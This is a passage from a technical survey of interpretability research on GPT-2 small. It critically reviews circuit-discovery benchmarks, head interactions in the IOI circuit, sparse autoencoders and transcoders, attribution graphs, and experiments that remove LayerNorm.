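| Learned mask (uniform gradient sampling) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.74 |

The information flow routes method uses no interventions and measures similarity between what one component writes and what another reads. Methods that select whole components do badly, partly because keeping a component also keeps all its outgoing connections, so their circuits can't be as sparse.

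EAP-IG with blended inputs had the best average on both measures across all tasks and models. The version that blends activations was close on CMD but has to repeat the process at each layer, so it needs about 60 passes in GPT-2 small instead of five. These are the benchmark's own baselines from 2025, and its public leaderboard accepts new methods.

On GPT-2 small, five methods score 0.02 or 0.03, so the test can't distinguish between them. The scores also barely measure how well a method finds the small circuits that researchers most want. Circuits with fewer than 2% of the connections make up 2% of the range of sizes, so failing completely on them would worsen a method's score by only about 0.02.

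Exact patching has the best score on GPT-2 small but does worse than random on the model with a known circuit. One possible reason is that it is slow and was run on fewer examples. Like the attribution methods, it also tests each connection separately, and those separate results may not predict the effect of removing hundreds of connections together.

### Scores that change with the method of ablation

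In the GPT-2 small column, replacing the counterfactual values with averages worsens EAP's distance from 0.03 to 0.29. But the benchmark also uses counterfactual prompts to evaluate the circuits, so it favours methods that searched with them, as *MIB* acknowledges. On the model with a known circuit, where the evaluation needs no ablation, averages do slightly better, at 0.78 against 0.73. That is a different model and measure, but it suggests that much of the apparent advantage of counterfactual prompts comes from using them in both the search and the evaluation.

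The second prompt also largely defines the task, a point *MIB* credits to Miller and colleagues (2024). Hanna and colleagues changed only the repeated name in each IOI sentence, so that "John gave" might become "Sally gave". Because "Mary" comes earlier in the sentence, the attention mask prevents this change from affecting the vectors at "Mary". Those vectors are identical in both runs, so patching them has no effect, however much the answer depends on them. Wang and colleagues' three-name sentences do change those vectors.

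A faithfulness of 87% or 95% therefore applies only to one combination of prompts, ablation and metric, and scores from two papers are comparable only if all three match. The circuits aren't arbitrary, since several very different methods find circuits that score far better than random ones under the same conditions. But a circuit found with one kind of second prompt may lack components that would prove essential with another kind.

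### Heads that matter only in combination

Single-component tests have a further weakness, because the effect of one head can depend on which others are working. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, measured this directly for ten heads of the IOI circuit: three name movers, the four S-inhibition heads, induction head 5.5, duplicate-token head 3.0 and previous-token head 4.11. They tested all 1,024 combinations of intact and mean-ablated heads on five samples of prompts. (Doing the same for all 26 heads would take 67 million combinations.)

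The effect of restoring each head on the logit difference was calculated for every possible state of the other nine. Restoring name mover 10.0 lowers the logit difference by 0.24 when the other nine stay ablated, but raises it by 0.78 when they are in the most favourable state. For head 9.9, the effect ranges from −0.27 to 0.53, and is −0.05 when the other nine stay ablated.

Aghilar and colleagues conclude that ordinary patching nearly misses heads 9.9, 10.0 and 4.11, but this depends on whether the model starts out intact. When Wang and colleagues patched 9.9 or 10.0 in an otherwise intact model, the logit difference fell sharply. The 2026 paper defines a head's effect "alone" as its effect when the S-inhibition heads are ablated, so little steers a restored name mover towards "Mary".

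They also compared pairs of heads. If restoring head A alone raises the logit difference by 0.3 and restoring head B alone raises it by 0.2, the separate effects add up to 0.5. If restoring both raises it by 0.8, the extra 0.3 is synergy. If restoring both raises it by only 0.3, the missing 0.2 is redundancy. For each pair, they took the largest synergy and the largest redundancy that any set of the remaining heads produced. The table shows the averages of these values for each type of pair.

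| Pair of heads | Number of pairs | Synergy | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction and S-inhibition | 4 | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Induction and previous-token | 1 | 0.282 | 0.000 |
| Two name movers | 3 | 0.272 | 0.165 |
| Duplicate-token and S-inhibition | 4 | 0.266 | 0.000 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 6 | 0.200 | 0.039 |
| Duplicate-token and induction | 1 | 0.000 | 0.226 |

This fits the published circuit well. An induction head passes its information through the S-inhibition heads, so each does little without the other, and the pair shows synergy. The duplicate-token and induction heads supply the same information by separate routes, so either can partly replace the other.

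Head 9.6 is harder to explain because restoring it lowers the logit difference by 1.21 in the least favourable combination. Aghilar and colleagues connect this with the backup behaviour in the original study, but a merely redundant head should have an effect near zero there. Something else in that combination must make its output harmful.

Each figure for a head or pair is the most extreme value across hundreds of combinations, which tends to exaggerate it. Many of those combinations are also far from the model's normal state. The contrast between pairs in sequence and pairs in parallel is more convincing than the size of any one figure.

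### Greater-than: late MLPs do the comparison

Researchers have also applied these methods to other behaviours, and the roles of heads and MLPs differ from task to task. In the greater-than task, GPT-2 small is given "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" and should continue with two digits above 41. The score is the total probability of the endings 42 to 99 minus that of 00 to 41. The second prompt uses a start year ending in 01, which rules out almost no endings.

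In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien used patching to trace this behaviour. According to Conmy and colleagues' summary, earlier components, including attention heads, respond to the digits of the start year, and later components raise the logits of the years after it. The comparison takes place in the late-layer MLPs, whereas the published IOI circuit consists only of attention heads. This arrangement wasn't the only possible one, because a single head's OV matrix could in principle turn "41" into a vector that favours 42 to 99.

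### Acronyms: copying letters with few heads

*How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* examines a task that requires three predictions in a row. Given "The Cane Knee Lender (", the model should write C, K and L. The 800 test phrases combine random nouns, so GPT-2 can't have memorised the answers. On average, the right letter's logit is 2.22 higher than that of the highest-scoring wrong letter, which means odds of about 9 to 1 over that letter.

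The researchers patched in activations from prompts with a different current word, different earlier words or different earlier letters. Changing the current word showed that information about its capital letter stays at that word until about layer 8, where it starts to move to the position that predicts the next letter. Four "letter mover" heads (8.11, 9.9, 10.10 and 11.4) do most of the moving. The earlier words had a smaller influence, which passed through heads 1.0, 2.2 and 4.11, all of which attend to the previous token, and then through head 5.8 and two of the letter movers. With all the other heads mean-ablated, these eight heads matched the full model's performance. Restoring head 8.11 alone raised the logit difference for the third letter from about −1 to about 2.

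Patching the MLPs had no important effect. The patches differed only in their words or letters, so this result shows that the MLPs don't carry the identity of the letter, though the model may still need them for the task.

The weights support the account of the letter mover heads. These heads have to convert a letter token with a leading space, such as " C", into the same letter without the space, "C". The sum of the four heads' OV tables clearly shows this conversion for each letter, though head 8.11's table shows only a faint pattern on its own.

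For the first letter, the heads also need to find the first of the three words. Swapping the position vectors of the first and third capitals barely changed where head 8.11 attended. Swapping how strongly other heads attended from those two positions to the start of the text had a larger effect. That attention generally weakens further into a text, because each position's attention is divided among more tokens, so it can serve as a rough measure of position. When the researchers made both swaps, head 8.11 attended mostly to the third word instead of the first.

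Five of these eight heads also belong to the IOI circuit. Head 9.9 copies names in the IOI circuit and letters in this one, while heads 2.2 and 4.11 attend to the previous token in both. A head's role in one circuit is therefore best understood as one use of a more general operation.

### Sentiment: words early, context late?

Hatua (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, asks whether the model processes the sentiment of single words in different layers from the effects of context. Context can reverse a word's meaning, as in "not good" or a sarcastic "great". Hatua trained a linear probe on GPT-2 small's final layer that classified sentiment with 95% accuracy, then patched activations between contrasting sentences one layer at a time and recorded how the probe's output changed.

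Swapping a positive word for a negative one had its strongest effect in layers 0 to 3. There, the effect was concentrated at the word itself and varied little between sentences. The measure of variation averaged 0.04 in these layers and 0.36 in the later ones. This supports the idea that an early stage deals with individual words.

Hatua expected context to matter most in the middle layers and tested this on 8,000 pairs of sentences with negation, sarcasm, intensifiers and similar changes. The effect peaked in layer 11 for just over half of the types of change and in layers 0 to 2 for the rest, so none peaked in layers 4 to 7. (The paper gives the number of types as 14 in one place and 15 in another, so the exact share is uncertain.) Layers 8 to 11 accounted for 46% of the total effect, layers 4 to 7 for 39% and layers 0 to 3 for 15%.

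The middle layers' 39% is hard to reconcile with a sharp division into two stages. The method itself could also produce part of the pattern. The paper describes the intervention only as replacing a layer's activations. If that means the residual stream, an early patch at the changed word does little more than swap the word, and a late patch has a large effect on the probe because few layers remain to alter the patched activations. Patching the output of each head and MLP separately would show which layers add the information and which only pass it on. The experiment also measures the probe's output rather than GPT-2 small's next-word prediction.

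## Sparse autoencoders and transcoders trained on GPT-2 small

Circuit searches are limited to the parts that GPT-2's architecture defines, and some of those parts, such as head 9.9, have more than one use. Since 2023, researchers have also trained separate networks that split an activation into learned parts, hoping that each part will have one meaning.

### More features than dimensions

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features (properties of a text) than it has dimensions. The residual stream of GPT-2 small can have at most 768 perpendicular directions, but text has far more than 768 properties worth tracking.

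A toy example shows how this could work. Suppose a stream has only two dimensions and stores three features, as directions of length 1 at 120 degrees to each other:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only A is present, the vector is (1, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting the negative ones to zero leaves only A. If A and B are both present, the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features are detected at half strength. If all three are present, their directions add up to zero and none of the features can be detected. Superposition therefore works only if few features are present at once. All three features change the vector's first coordinate, so reading the residual stream one coordinate at a time would be confusing.

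### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such directions without being told what they are. It has an encoder, which turns an activation x into a long list of feature activations z, and a decoder, which turns z back into an approximation of x:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so x̂ is a weighted sum of the directions whose features are active. Training adjusts both matrices to minimise

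loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises activity, and λ sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy.

Penalising the number of active features would be more direct, but Barez and colleagues explain that this number stays constant under almost any small change to the weights, so gradient descent can't use it. They also explain that the decoder's columns usually have a fixed length of 1 because the network could otherwise halve every activation and double every column, which would halve the penalty without making the activations sparser.

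The penalty makes the SAE underestimate feature strengths, an effect called shrinkage. If a single feature is present with strength s and the SAE gives it activation z, the loss is (s − z)² + λz. This loss is smallest at z = s − λ/2, which is always below the true strength. Top-k SAEs avoid shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest activations.

Researchers usually report two scores. One is the average number of active features per token, often written L0. The other is how much the language model's loss rises when the reconstruction x̂ replaces x and the remaining layers run as usual. Either score is easy to improve at the expense of the other.

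### The dictionaries for GPT-2 small

Bloom's 2024 post, *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, describes twelve SAEs, one for the residual stream entering each layer. Each has 24,576 features, or 32 per dimension of the stream. Training took about three hours on 300 million tokens of OpenWebText.

| Stream entering layer | Active features per token | Variance explained | Features that ever fire | Loss with reconstruction |
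|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 99.2% | 80% | 3.32 |
| 3 | 26 | 97.0% | 86% | 3.48 |
| 6 | 50 | 93.9% | 100% | 3.44 |
| 9 | 71 | 92.1% | 100% | 3.45 |
| 11 | 59 | 93.3% | 100% | 3.57 |

In the worst case, layer 11, the loss rises by about 0.27, so the probability the model typically gives to the correct next token falls by about a quarter. The variance figures may overstate how well the SAEs work, because an SAE for the middle layers could score well by reproducing little more than the one direction that dominates the variance there.

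The number of active features rises with depth, but this doesn't prove that later layers represent more things, because the pressure towards sparsity also weakens. Bloom used the same sparsity coefficient, λ, for every layer, while the activation vectors grow longer with depth. Reconstruction error grows with the square of their length, but the sparsity penalty grows only in proportion to it. Bloom also reported a bug in the technique meant to revive features that never fire, but concluded after investigating that the SAEs were still quite good.

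The post's examples include a layer 2 feature that promotes the first names of presidents, a layer 5 feature for thanks and apologies, and a layer 10 feature for violence and conflict.

A second set of SAEs reconstructs the outputs of the attention layers. According to *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small*, an interim report from early 2024, these SAEs had fewer than 20 active features on average and often recovered over 80% of the loss. If deleting an attention layer's output would raise the model's loss by 1, replacing that output with the SAE's reconstruction would often raise it by less than 0.2. Bloom's table uses a different scale, so one can't rank the two sets against each other.

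The full study, *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024), followed later that year. Kissane and colleagues trained SAEs on attention layer outputs in several model families and used them to examine every head in GPT-2 small. They estimated that at least 90% of the heads have multiple unrelated roles. From the features, they also hypothesized that a model has so many apparently redundant induction heads because some respond when a long stretch of text repeats and others when only a short one does. They confirmed this with further analysis, and found that features in the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit act as causally meaningful intermediate steps.

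OpenAI's dictionaries come from its 2024 study of how SAEs scale, which used the top-k design. Barez and colleagues give 32 as the study's typical value of k. Fixing k in advance removes the need to tune λ, which makes dictionaries of different sizes easier to compare.

### Following features from layer to layer

Bloom trained each SAE separately, so feature 500 at layer 5 is unrelated to feature 500 at layer 6. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* removes this problem by training one SAE on the residual stream from every layer. If information stays in the stream, the same feature should be active at many layers.

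*Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* reports that individual features were active at several layers when measured across many texts, but that for a single token a feature was more likely to be active at only one layer. Features spanned more layers in larger transformers. Using the tuned lens to correct for the drift in coordinates did not obviously make features span more layers.

A researcher therefore also needs to know how one feature gives rise to another, and the MLPs make this hard to determine. An SAE feature usually combines many neurons, each with its own GELU curve. Patching or gradients can measure how a feature before an MLP affects one after it, but only on a given text. For example, such a test might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature, but not whether it always does so or whether English surnames would have the same effect.

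### Transcoders

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), got around this by replacing the MLP itself. A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it receives the MLP's input and learns to produce the MLP's output:

loss = ‖MLP(x) − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

Each transcoder feature has an encoder vector e, which determines when it fires, and a decoder vector d, which it adds to the stream. If an earlier feature fires with strength z, its direct contribution to a later feature's input at the same position is

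contribution = z × (d · e)

where d belongs to the earlier feature and e to the later one. Only z depends on the text. The dot product d · e comes from the weights and is the same for every text, so a researcher can list a feature's strongest possible inputs without running the model. (LayerNorm makes this approximate, as it does for attention heads.)

If an attention head carries the information from another position, its OV matrix goes between the two vectors and its attention weight a multiplies the result:

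contribution = a × z × (eᵀ W_OV d)

As with neurons, comparing e with the token embeddings shows which tokens would activate a feature. For one feature in the first MLP, the highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", endings of Polish and other Eastern European surnames.

Replacing an MLP with a transcoder is useful only if the replacement is accurate. In GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, transcoders did at least as well as SAEs trained on MLP outputs at similar sparsity. Dunefsky and colleagues chose the learning rate for the transcoders and reused it for the SAEs, which may have disadvantaged the SAEs. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, they could interpret 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features.

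### Tracing one feature without seeing the text

People who know which texts activate a feature can easily find a circuit that seems to explain it. Dunefsky and colleagues therefore tried to work out what some features meant without looking at the text. One was feature 355 in the layer 8 transcoder of GPT-2 small. They picked a prompt on which it fired strongly at token 37 and searched backwards for the features that contributed most, keeping only the strongest paths at each step.

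| Token position | Contributing features | Tokens linked to them by the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | Layer 0, features 16632 and 9188; layer 6, feature 11831 | Variants of ";" |
| 36 | Layer 0, feature 13196 | Years such as "1973" and "1967" |
| 35 | Layer 6, feature 21046 | Surnames |
| 31 | Layer 0, feature 10109 | "(" |

The pattern was an opening bracket, a surname, a year and a semicolon, so they guessed that feature 355 fires on semicolons in academic citations. When they looked at the texts, the strongest examples did include such citations, and the prompt they had traced contained "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

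The trace alone didn't show that token 35, directly before the year, is the comma after "Poeck", not the name. By layer 6, attention had presumably brought information about the surname to the comma, where it activated a surname feature.

Features in the first MLP often correspond to single tokens, so seeing which ones are active comes close to seeing the text. Six of the case studies therefore used a stricter rule that also hid those activations. All the traces treat attention weights as given, so they can show that a head moved information from one token to another, but not why it attended to the source token.

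### Greater-than with fewer parts

Dunefsky and colleagues then returned to the greater-than task. Their trace led from the start year through head 9.1 to features in the layer 10 MLP, as in the original study. The most variable of these features responded to start years in a particular range and raised the logits of the years after it.

Features were compared with neurons by keeping only the most variable of each and setting the rest to zero. When fewer than 24 were kept, features performed better than the same number of neurons, and a handful of features recovered most of the original performance. Adding the 24th feature, which raises the logits of all years about equally, sharply reduced performance. Even without that feature, the transcoder didn't fully match the original MLP. The features describe the MLP more concisely than the neurons do, but they leave out some of what it does.

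### Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

With one transcoder per layer, a property that persists through the model can appear as a new feature in each layer. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) explains that a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) avoids many of these duplicates by letting an early feature contribute to later MLP outputs as well. The reconstruction of the MLP output in layer l is

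m̂ₗ = Σ Wᵏ→ˡ zᵏ + bₗ

where the sum runs over all layers k up to and including l. Each feature has one encoder vector but a separate decoder vector for every layer that it writes to.

Anthropic introduced cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), together with attribution graphs, which show how features affect one another and the output on a particular prompt. The nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the possible next tokens and error terms for what the CLT fails to reproduce. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) expresses an edge as the product of the earlier feature's decoder vector, a Jacobian matrix and the later feature's encoder vector. The Jacobian describes how the residual stream carries the signal between the two features when the attention patterns and other nonlinear steps are held fixed.

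Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Goodfire, EleutherAI, Google DeepMind and Decode, have since replicated and extended the method, but few applications of CLTs have been published. The most detailed one for GPT-2 small is *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* (2025), from the interpretability company Goodfire, which again uses the greater-than task. Goodfire trained a CLT with 49,152 features per layer, or 589,824 in total. Because it has so many decoder vectors, the CLT has about 3.4 billion weights, 27 times as many as GPT-2 small. Its token accuracy was 59%, which presumably means that replacing all the MLPs left the top prediction unchanged 59% of the time.

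Goodfire built a graph for "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" and then tested the most influential features on other start years. Several features promoted larger numbers. Feature 425104 in layer 8 fired most strongly on later dates in texts full of years, including one in Roman numerals. But in the greater-than prompts it promoted years above 60 almost regardless of the start year, so it would promote 62 even when the start year was 1790.

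Other features were very narrow. One was active only for start years 06 to 14, and another only for 11. This may be partly because Goodfire chose all the features from a single prompt whose start year was 11. One influential feature promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. Another promoted even numbers after odd ones, and in ordinary text it fired just before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons".

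The neurons in the 2023 study followed the greater-than pattern more cleanly. Goodfire suggests that aggregating over many prompts might remove some of the distracting features. The mismatch between a feature's top examples and its effect on the logits remains unexplained, although the effects were measured one feature at a time and features interact in the full model.

Draye and colleagues' open-source library makes such experiments easier to repeat. Their example graph of GPT-2 completing 'The opposite of "large" is' has a replacement score of 0.77, which is roughly the share of the influence between the input and the prediction that passes through features instead of error terms.

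Draye and colleagues list the fixed attention patterns as a limitation. For the sentence about Mary and John, such a graph could show a name mover carrying "Mary" to the final "to", but it would miss the main contribution of the S-inhibition heads, which is to change where the name movers attend.

CLTs may also hide intermediate steps. If layer 5 uses the output of the layer 2 MLP, and layer 8 uses the result from layer 5, a CLT feature in layer 2 could still write directly to the outputs of layers 5 and 8. The graph would then show two separate one-step effects instead of a chain. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful*, a post on LessWrong, demonstrates this kind of error in a toy model whose true circuit is known. It shows that a CLT can produce the right output through the wrong steps, but not how often this happens in GPT-2.

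### What the features show about IOI failures

In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (May 2026), Moghadasi and Ghaderi used Bloom's layer 8 SAE to look for features that distinguish GPT-2 small's failures on IOI from its successes. They generated 300 prompts from four templates, 29 names and eight objects that one person gives another. They averaged each feature's activation over the last three tokens and compared the averages for successful and failed prompts.

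The model got 239 of the 300 right, or 79.7%. Moghadasi and Ghaderi describe this result as within the range of the original paper, but it isn't comparable to the 99.3% that Wang and colleagues measured in 2022, because the two studies count success differently. Wang and colleagues counted a success whenever the right name had a higher logit than the wrong one. Moghadasi and Ghaderi had the model generate text and required the first word to be the right name, so "the" or "him" counts as a failure even if the right name is far ahead of the wrong one. The right name gets only about half of the probability on average, so another word can easily come first.

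Of the 24,576 features, 146 differed significantly between failures and successes. The strongest, feature 17,491, was on average 56 times as active on failures as on successes. Its automatically generated label refers to cryptographic keys, and it was barely active unless the object in the sentence was "the keys". The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts about keys and on 19 of the other 255.

An appealing explanation would be that GPT-2 small confuses door keys with encryption keys and so loses track of the names. Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested this in three ways:

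- They removed the feature's contribution to the stream at every position. The number of correct answers on the keys prompts went from three to two, so removing it didn't help.
- They trained a simple classifier to predict failure. The 100 best features scored 0.927 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the raw 768 numbers scored 0.929.
- They generated new sets of prompts with four other random seeds. The model still failed on at least 75% of the keys prompts, but a different feature came top each time.

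The last test provides little evidence about whether SAE training is stable, because every run used the same SAE. The features that ranked first in the other runs were all among the top five in the original run, with almost equal scores, so small differences between the prompts could reorder them.

A simpler explanation may be that GPT-2 small wrote "the", which often follows "the keys to" in ordinary English, as in "the keys to the house". The audit's scoring rule would count this as a failure even if the model hadn't confused the two people. Comparing the logits of the two names on the keys prompts would show whether it confused them. Without those prompts, accuracy was 92.5%, and only five features still differed significantly.

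### Are the features really the model's?

A good label and a strong correlation are therefore not enough to show that the model uses a feature. More basically, the dictionary may not describe the model accurately. The loss rises when Bloom's reconstructions replace the residual stream, so the reconstructions lack something that later layers use. Bloom compares this to DNA sequencing, where one would doubt the sequencer if a bacterium didn't work with the sequenced DNA put back in. Attribution graphs show the missing part as error terms but don't explain what it contains.

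A dictionary's features also depend on how it was trained. A larger SAE may split one feature into several narrower ones, and a specific feature may take over some of the cases in which a general one should fire. Barez and colleagues list both as known failure modes of SAEs, along with features that change with the random seed used in training. Two dictionaries could therefore describe the same activation differently and reconstruct it equally well. Researchers who treat features as a convenient description can accept this, but it is a serious problem for anyone who claims to have found the model's own units.

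Researchers can use IOI to test SAEs against something better understood. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues built supervised dictionaries for GPT-2 small, using labels for the properties that matter in the task. The SAEs found some interpretable features but were less successful than the supervised dictionaries at controlling the model's answers. *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task* criticizes those tests as mostly exploratory and not designed to get the best performance from the SAEs. It finds that SAEs can match the supervised features at steering.

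An SAE that steers the model as well as supervised directions do may not have found the same variables. But supervised directions are available only when someone already knows what to look for. Barez and colleagues recommend supervised methods for studying a known behaviour and SAEs for discovering what a model represents, so SAEs could do worse than supervised methods on IOI and still be useful for discovery.

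The broadest criticism came in September 2026 from Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*. They note that researchers usually test SAEs and transcoders on ordinary text, and ask what happens when someone rewords a sentence. For each token, they compared the 20 most active features before and after the change. The overlap is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. These are the averages over the layers of GPT-2 small:

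| Change to the text | SAE | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| One word replaced by a synonym | 0.37 | 0.79 |
| All earlier content words replaced by synonyms | 0.18 | 0.62 |
| Sentence rephrased by a language model | 0.13 | 0.54 |

An overlap of 0.37 means that about 11 of the 20 features stay the same, and 0.13 means about five. The transcoder's features are much more stable. Some of the changes may be legitimate, since a dictionary synonym can have a different meaning in context.

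Ladner and Althoff also used formal verification to prove a limit on the error across a whole region of possible inputs, instead of testing examples. The region includes the synonyms' vectors and mixtures of them. They found substantial errors at every layer of GPT-2 small and larger ones in later layers, arguably too large for meaningful interpretation. However, they measured the absolute error in the worst coordinate, and the residual stream's vectors grow with depth, so part of the increase may only reflect the vectors' greater length.

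Ladner and Althoff then retrained OpenAI's layer 6 SAE to keep the error small throughout the region. This cut the proven limit on the error by about 90%, and the SAE used 81% fewer active features. Yet they could guarantee the survival of only two or three of the top 20 features when the text was reworded. They attribute this partly to GPT-2. Its predicted next token changed in 21% of cases when they replaced a single word with a synonym, so a faithful description of the model should change too.

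## Removing LayerNorm and deleting or swapping layers

Most tracing methods leave GPT-2 small unchanged and make simplifying assumptions about it. Direct logit attribution, for example, treats the σ of the final LayerNorm as a constant, and people who draw circuit diagrams assume that the model's layers have to run in order. Some researchers have tested such assumptions by retraining the model without LayerNorm, and others by deleting or reordering its layers.

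### Replacing LayerNorm with a fixed linear map

Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, removed LayerNorm's only nonlinear step by replacing σ with a constant σ̄, its average over a sample of text:

FakeLN(v) = g × (v − mean(v)) / σ̄ + b

This map folds into the next matrix, so no separate normalisation step remains. When Heimersheim froze every σ at once, the model broke beyond repair, even though σ varies little between tokens other than the first token and end-of-document markers. In some runs the loss stayed far above 20, whereas guessing uniformly among all 50,257 tokens would give a loss of 10.8.

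Removing the LayerNorms one at a time worked, because further training on OpenWebText let the other weights adapt after each removal. The procedure was:

1. Train for about 200 steps with every LayerNorm in place.
2. Fix σ at the input to the first MLP, train for a few more steps, and continue layer by layer to the last MLP.
3. Do the same for the inputs to the attention heads' queries and keys.
4. Do the same for the inputs to their values, which are more sensitive to the change.
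5. Fix σ in the final LayerNorm.
6. Until this point, the first token and end-of-document markers have their own, larger constant. Remove these exceptions too.

This took about 500 million tokens and two hours on one A100 graphics card. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2 in 2025. It compares each altered model with the original and with a control that had the same amount of extra training but kept its LayerNorms. The table gives each model's loss on OpenWebText and on a filtered version of the Pile.

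| Model | OpenWebText: original | Control | No LayerNorm | Filtered Pile: original | Control | No LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| Medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| Large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

On OpenWebText, the altered models had lower loss than the originals, but only because they had extra training on that dataset. Compared with the controls, removal raised the loss by 0.067 for GPT-2 small and 0.025 for XL. This lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by about 6% in the small model and 2.5% in XL. Training for longer didn't close the gap. Heimersheim's small model had a gap of 0.034 on OpenWebText and 0.05 on the Pile. Heimersheim estimated that a gap of 0.05 is equivalent to shrinking the model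 from 117 to 93 million parameters.

XL also failed badly on a few texts. On the unfiltered Pile, its average loss without LayerNorm was 130, against 2.4 for the original, although the median rose only from 1.01 to 1.09. The filter excludes texts with tokens that never occur in OpenWebText, such as certain control characters. A fixed divisor can't shrink an unusually long vector to a normal length, which may be why a few texts raised the average so much.

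### What becomes exact and what does not

The researchers used the altered models to check how much error LayerNorm causes in direct logit attribution. For every head in GPT-2 small, they compared its attribution to the correct token with the actual change in that token's logit when they subtracted the head's output from the final stream and recomputed σ, using 1,000 texts of 512 tokens. The average error was 49% of the average effect in the original model and 58% in the control. It was zero in the model without LayerNorm, as the algebra requires.

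An error of 49% casts doubt on Heimersheim's suggestion that freezing σ probably doesn't hide important behaviour. Heimersheim based this on how easily the model learned to work without LayerNorm, but the original model never had to learn this. However, the 49% figure is for single logits. If removing a head changes σ, the token's whole logit is rescaled, so the error depends partly on how large that logit is. Studies of IOI use the difference between two logits, for which the error could be smaller or larger.

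Even exact attribution covers only a head's direct effect, so erasure by later components can still make it misleading.

Removing LayerNorm didn't make attribution patching, which estimates patching effects from derivatives, more accurate. Researchers had expected it to, because LayerNorm discards a vector's length, so patching along the direction in which the stream already points has a derivative of zero even when a large patch would matter. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* tests this on 480 IOI prompts by patching the stream before each layer, where the estimates are known to be poor. Removing LayerNorm lowered the accuracy score by 0.026 on average compared with the control, with a standard deviation of 0.082 between layers. The researchers attribute the lack of improvement to the remaining nonlinearities, such as the MLPs and the softmax in attention.

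### Neurons that work through LayerNorm

The original GPT-2 does use σ for at least one purpose. Some neurons in its last MLP, called "entropy neurons", have very large output weights but almost no direct effect on the logits. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) explained in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* how these neurons affect the prediction through σ.

The unembedding of GPT-2 small gives almost no weight to about a dozen of the stream's 768 dimensions. Confidence neurons write almost exclusively in those dimensions. Their output makes the final vector longer without favouring any token, so the last LayerNorm divides by a larger σ and all the logits shrink together. Suppose three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0, which give probabilities of 87%, 12% and 2%. If a neuron doubles σ, the logits become 2, 1 and 0 and the probabilities become 67%, 24% and 9%, so the model is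 less confident but ranks the tokens in the same order.

To test this, Stolfo and colleagues set neurons to their average activation, once with σ free to change and once with σ frozen. Freezing σ did not significantly change the effect on the loss for 100 random neurons in GPT-2 small, but it removed much of the effect for six confidence neurons, and nearly all of it for some. Direct logit attribution would miss these neurons, because it freezes σ and they have almost no component along any token's direction. They also appear to be useful because, when a text repeats itself, they lower the model's confidence that the repetition will continue, which limits the loss when it doesn't.

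The neurons stop working in a model without LayerNorm, as they should if this account is right. Replacing the activation of any of the three strongest confidence neurons with its average raised the loss in GPT-2 medium but had no effect in the copy without LayerNorm.

The altered copy was also overconfident. The entropy of its predictions, a measure of how widely they spread the probability, fell from 2.86 to 2.53. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints 0.0019, but its confidence interval is 0.018 to 0.020.) Losing the confidence neurons probably explains only part of this. The researchers suspect other causes, and the neurons weakened even in the control, which kept its LayerNorms.

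### Whether the copy describes the original

A model without LayerNorm is useful for understanding at least one language model completely, which was Heimersheim's main aim. Using it to explain the original GPT-2 small is riskier. Heimersheim didn't know whether findings would transfer, and the 2025 paper recommends caution because the two models' internals are similar but not identical.

In GPT-2 medium, the vector at the first position normally reaches a length of about 3,600, but in the copy without LayerNorm it stays between about 300 and 500. The share of heads that give the first token at least 30% of their attention fell from 55% to 45%. A study of how GPT-2 uses the first position, or how it controls its confidence, would reach different conclusions on the copy.

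The copy could still be useful for forming a hypothesis about a circuit such as IOI. Patching the residual stream on IOI prompts gave similar results in the original, the control and the copy, although this doesn't show that the same heads perform the task in all three. A researcher would need to repeat the key interventions on the original weights.

The claims about LayerNorm have also become more modest. According to the 2025 abstract, LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". The ICLR 2026 version, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, concludes only that these models can perform comparably without it. That weaker claim is easier to reconcile with the confidence neurons.

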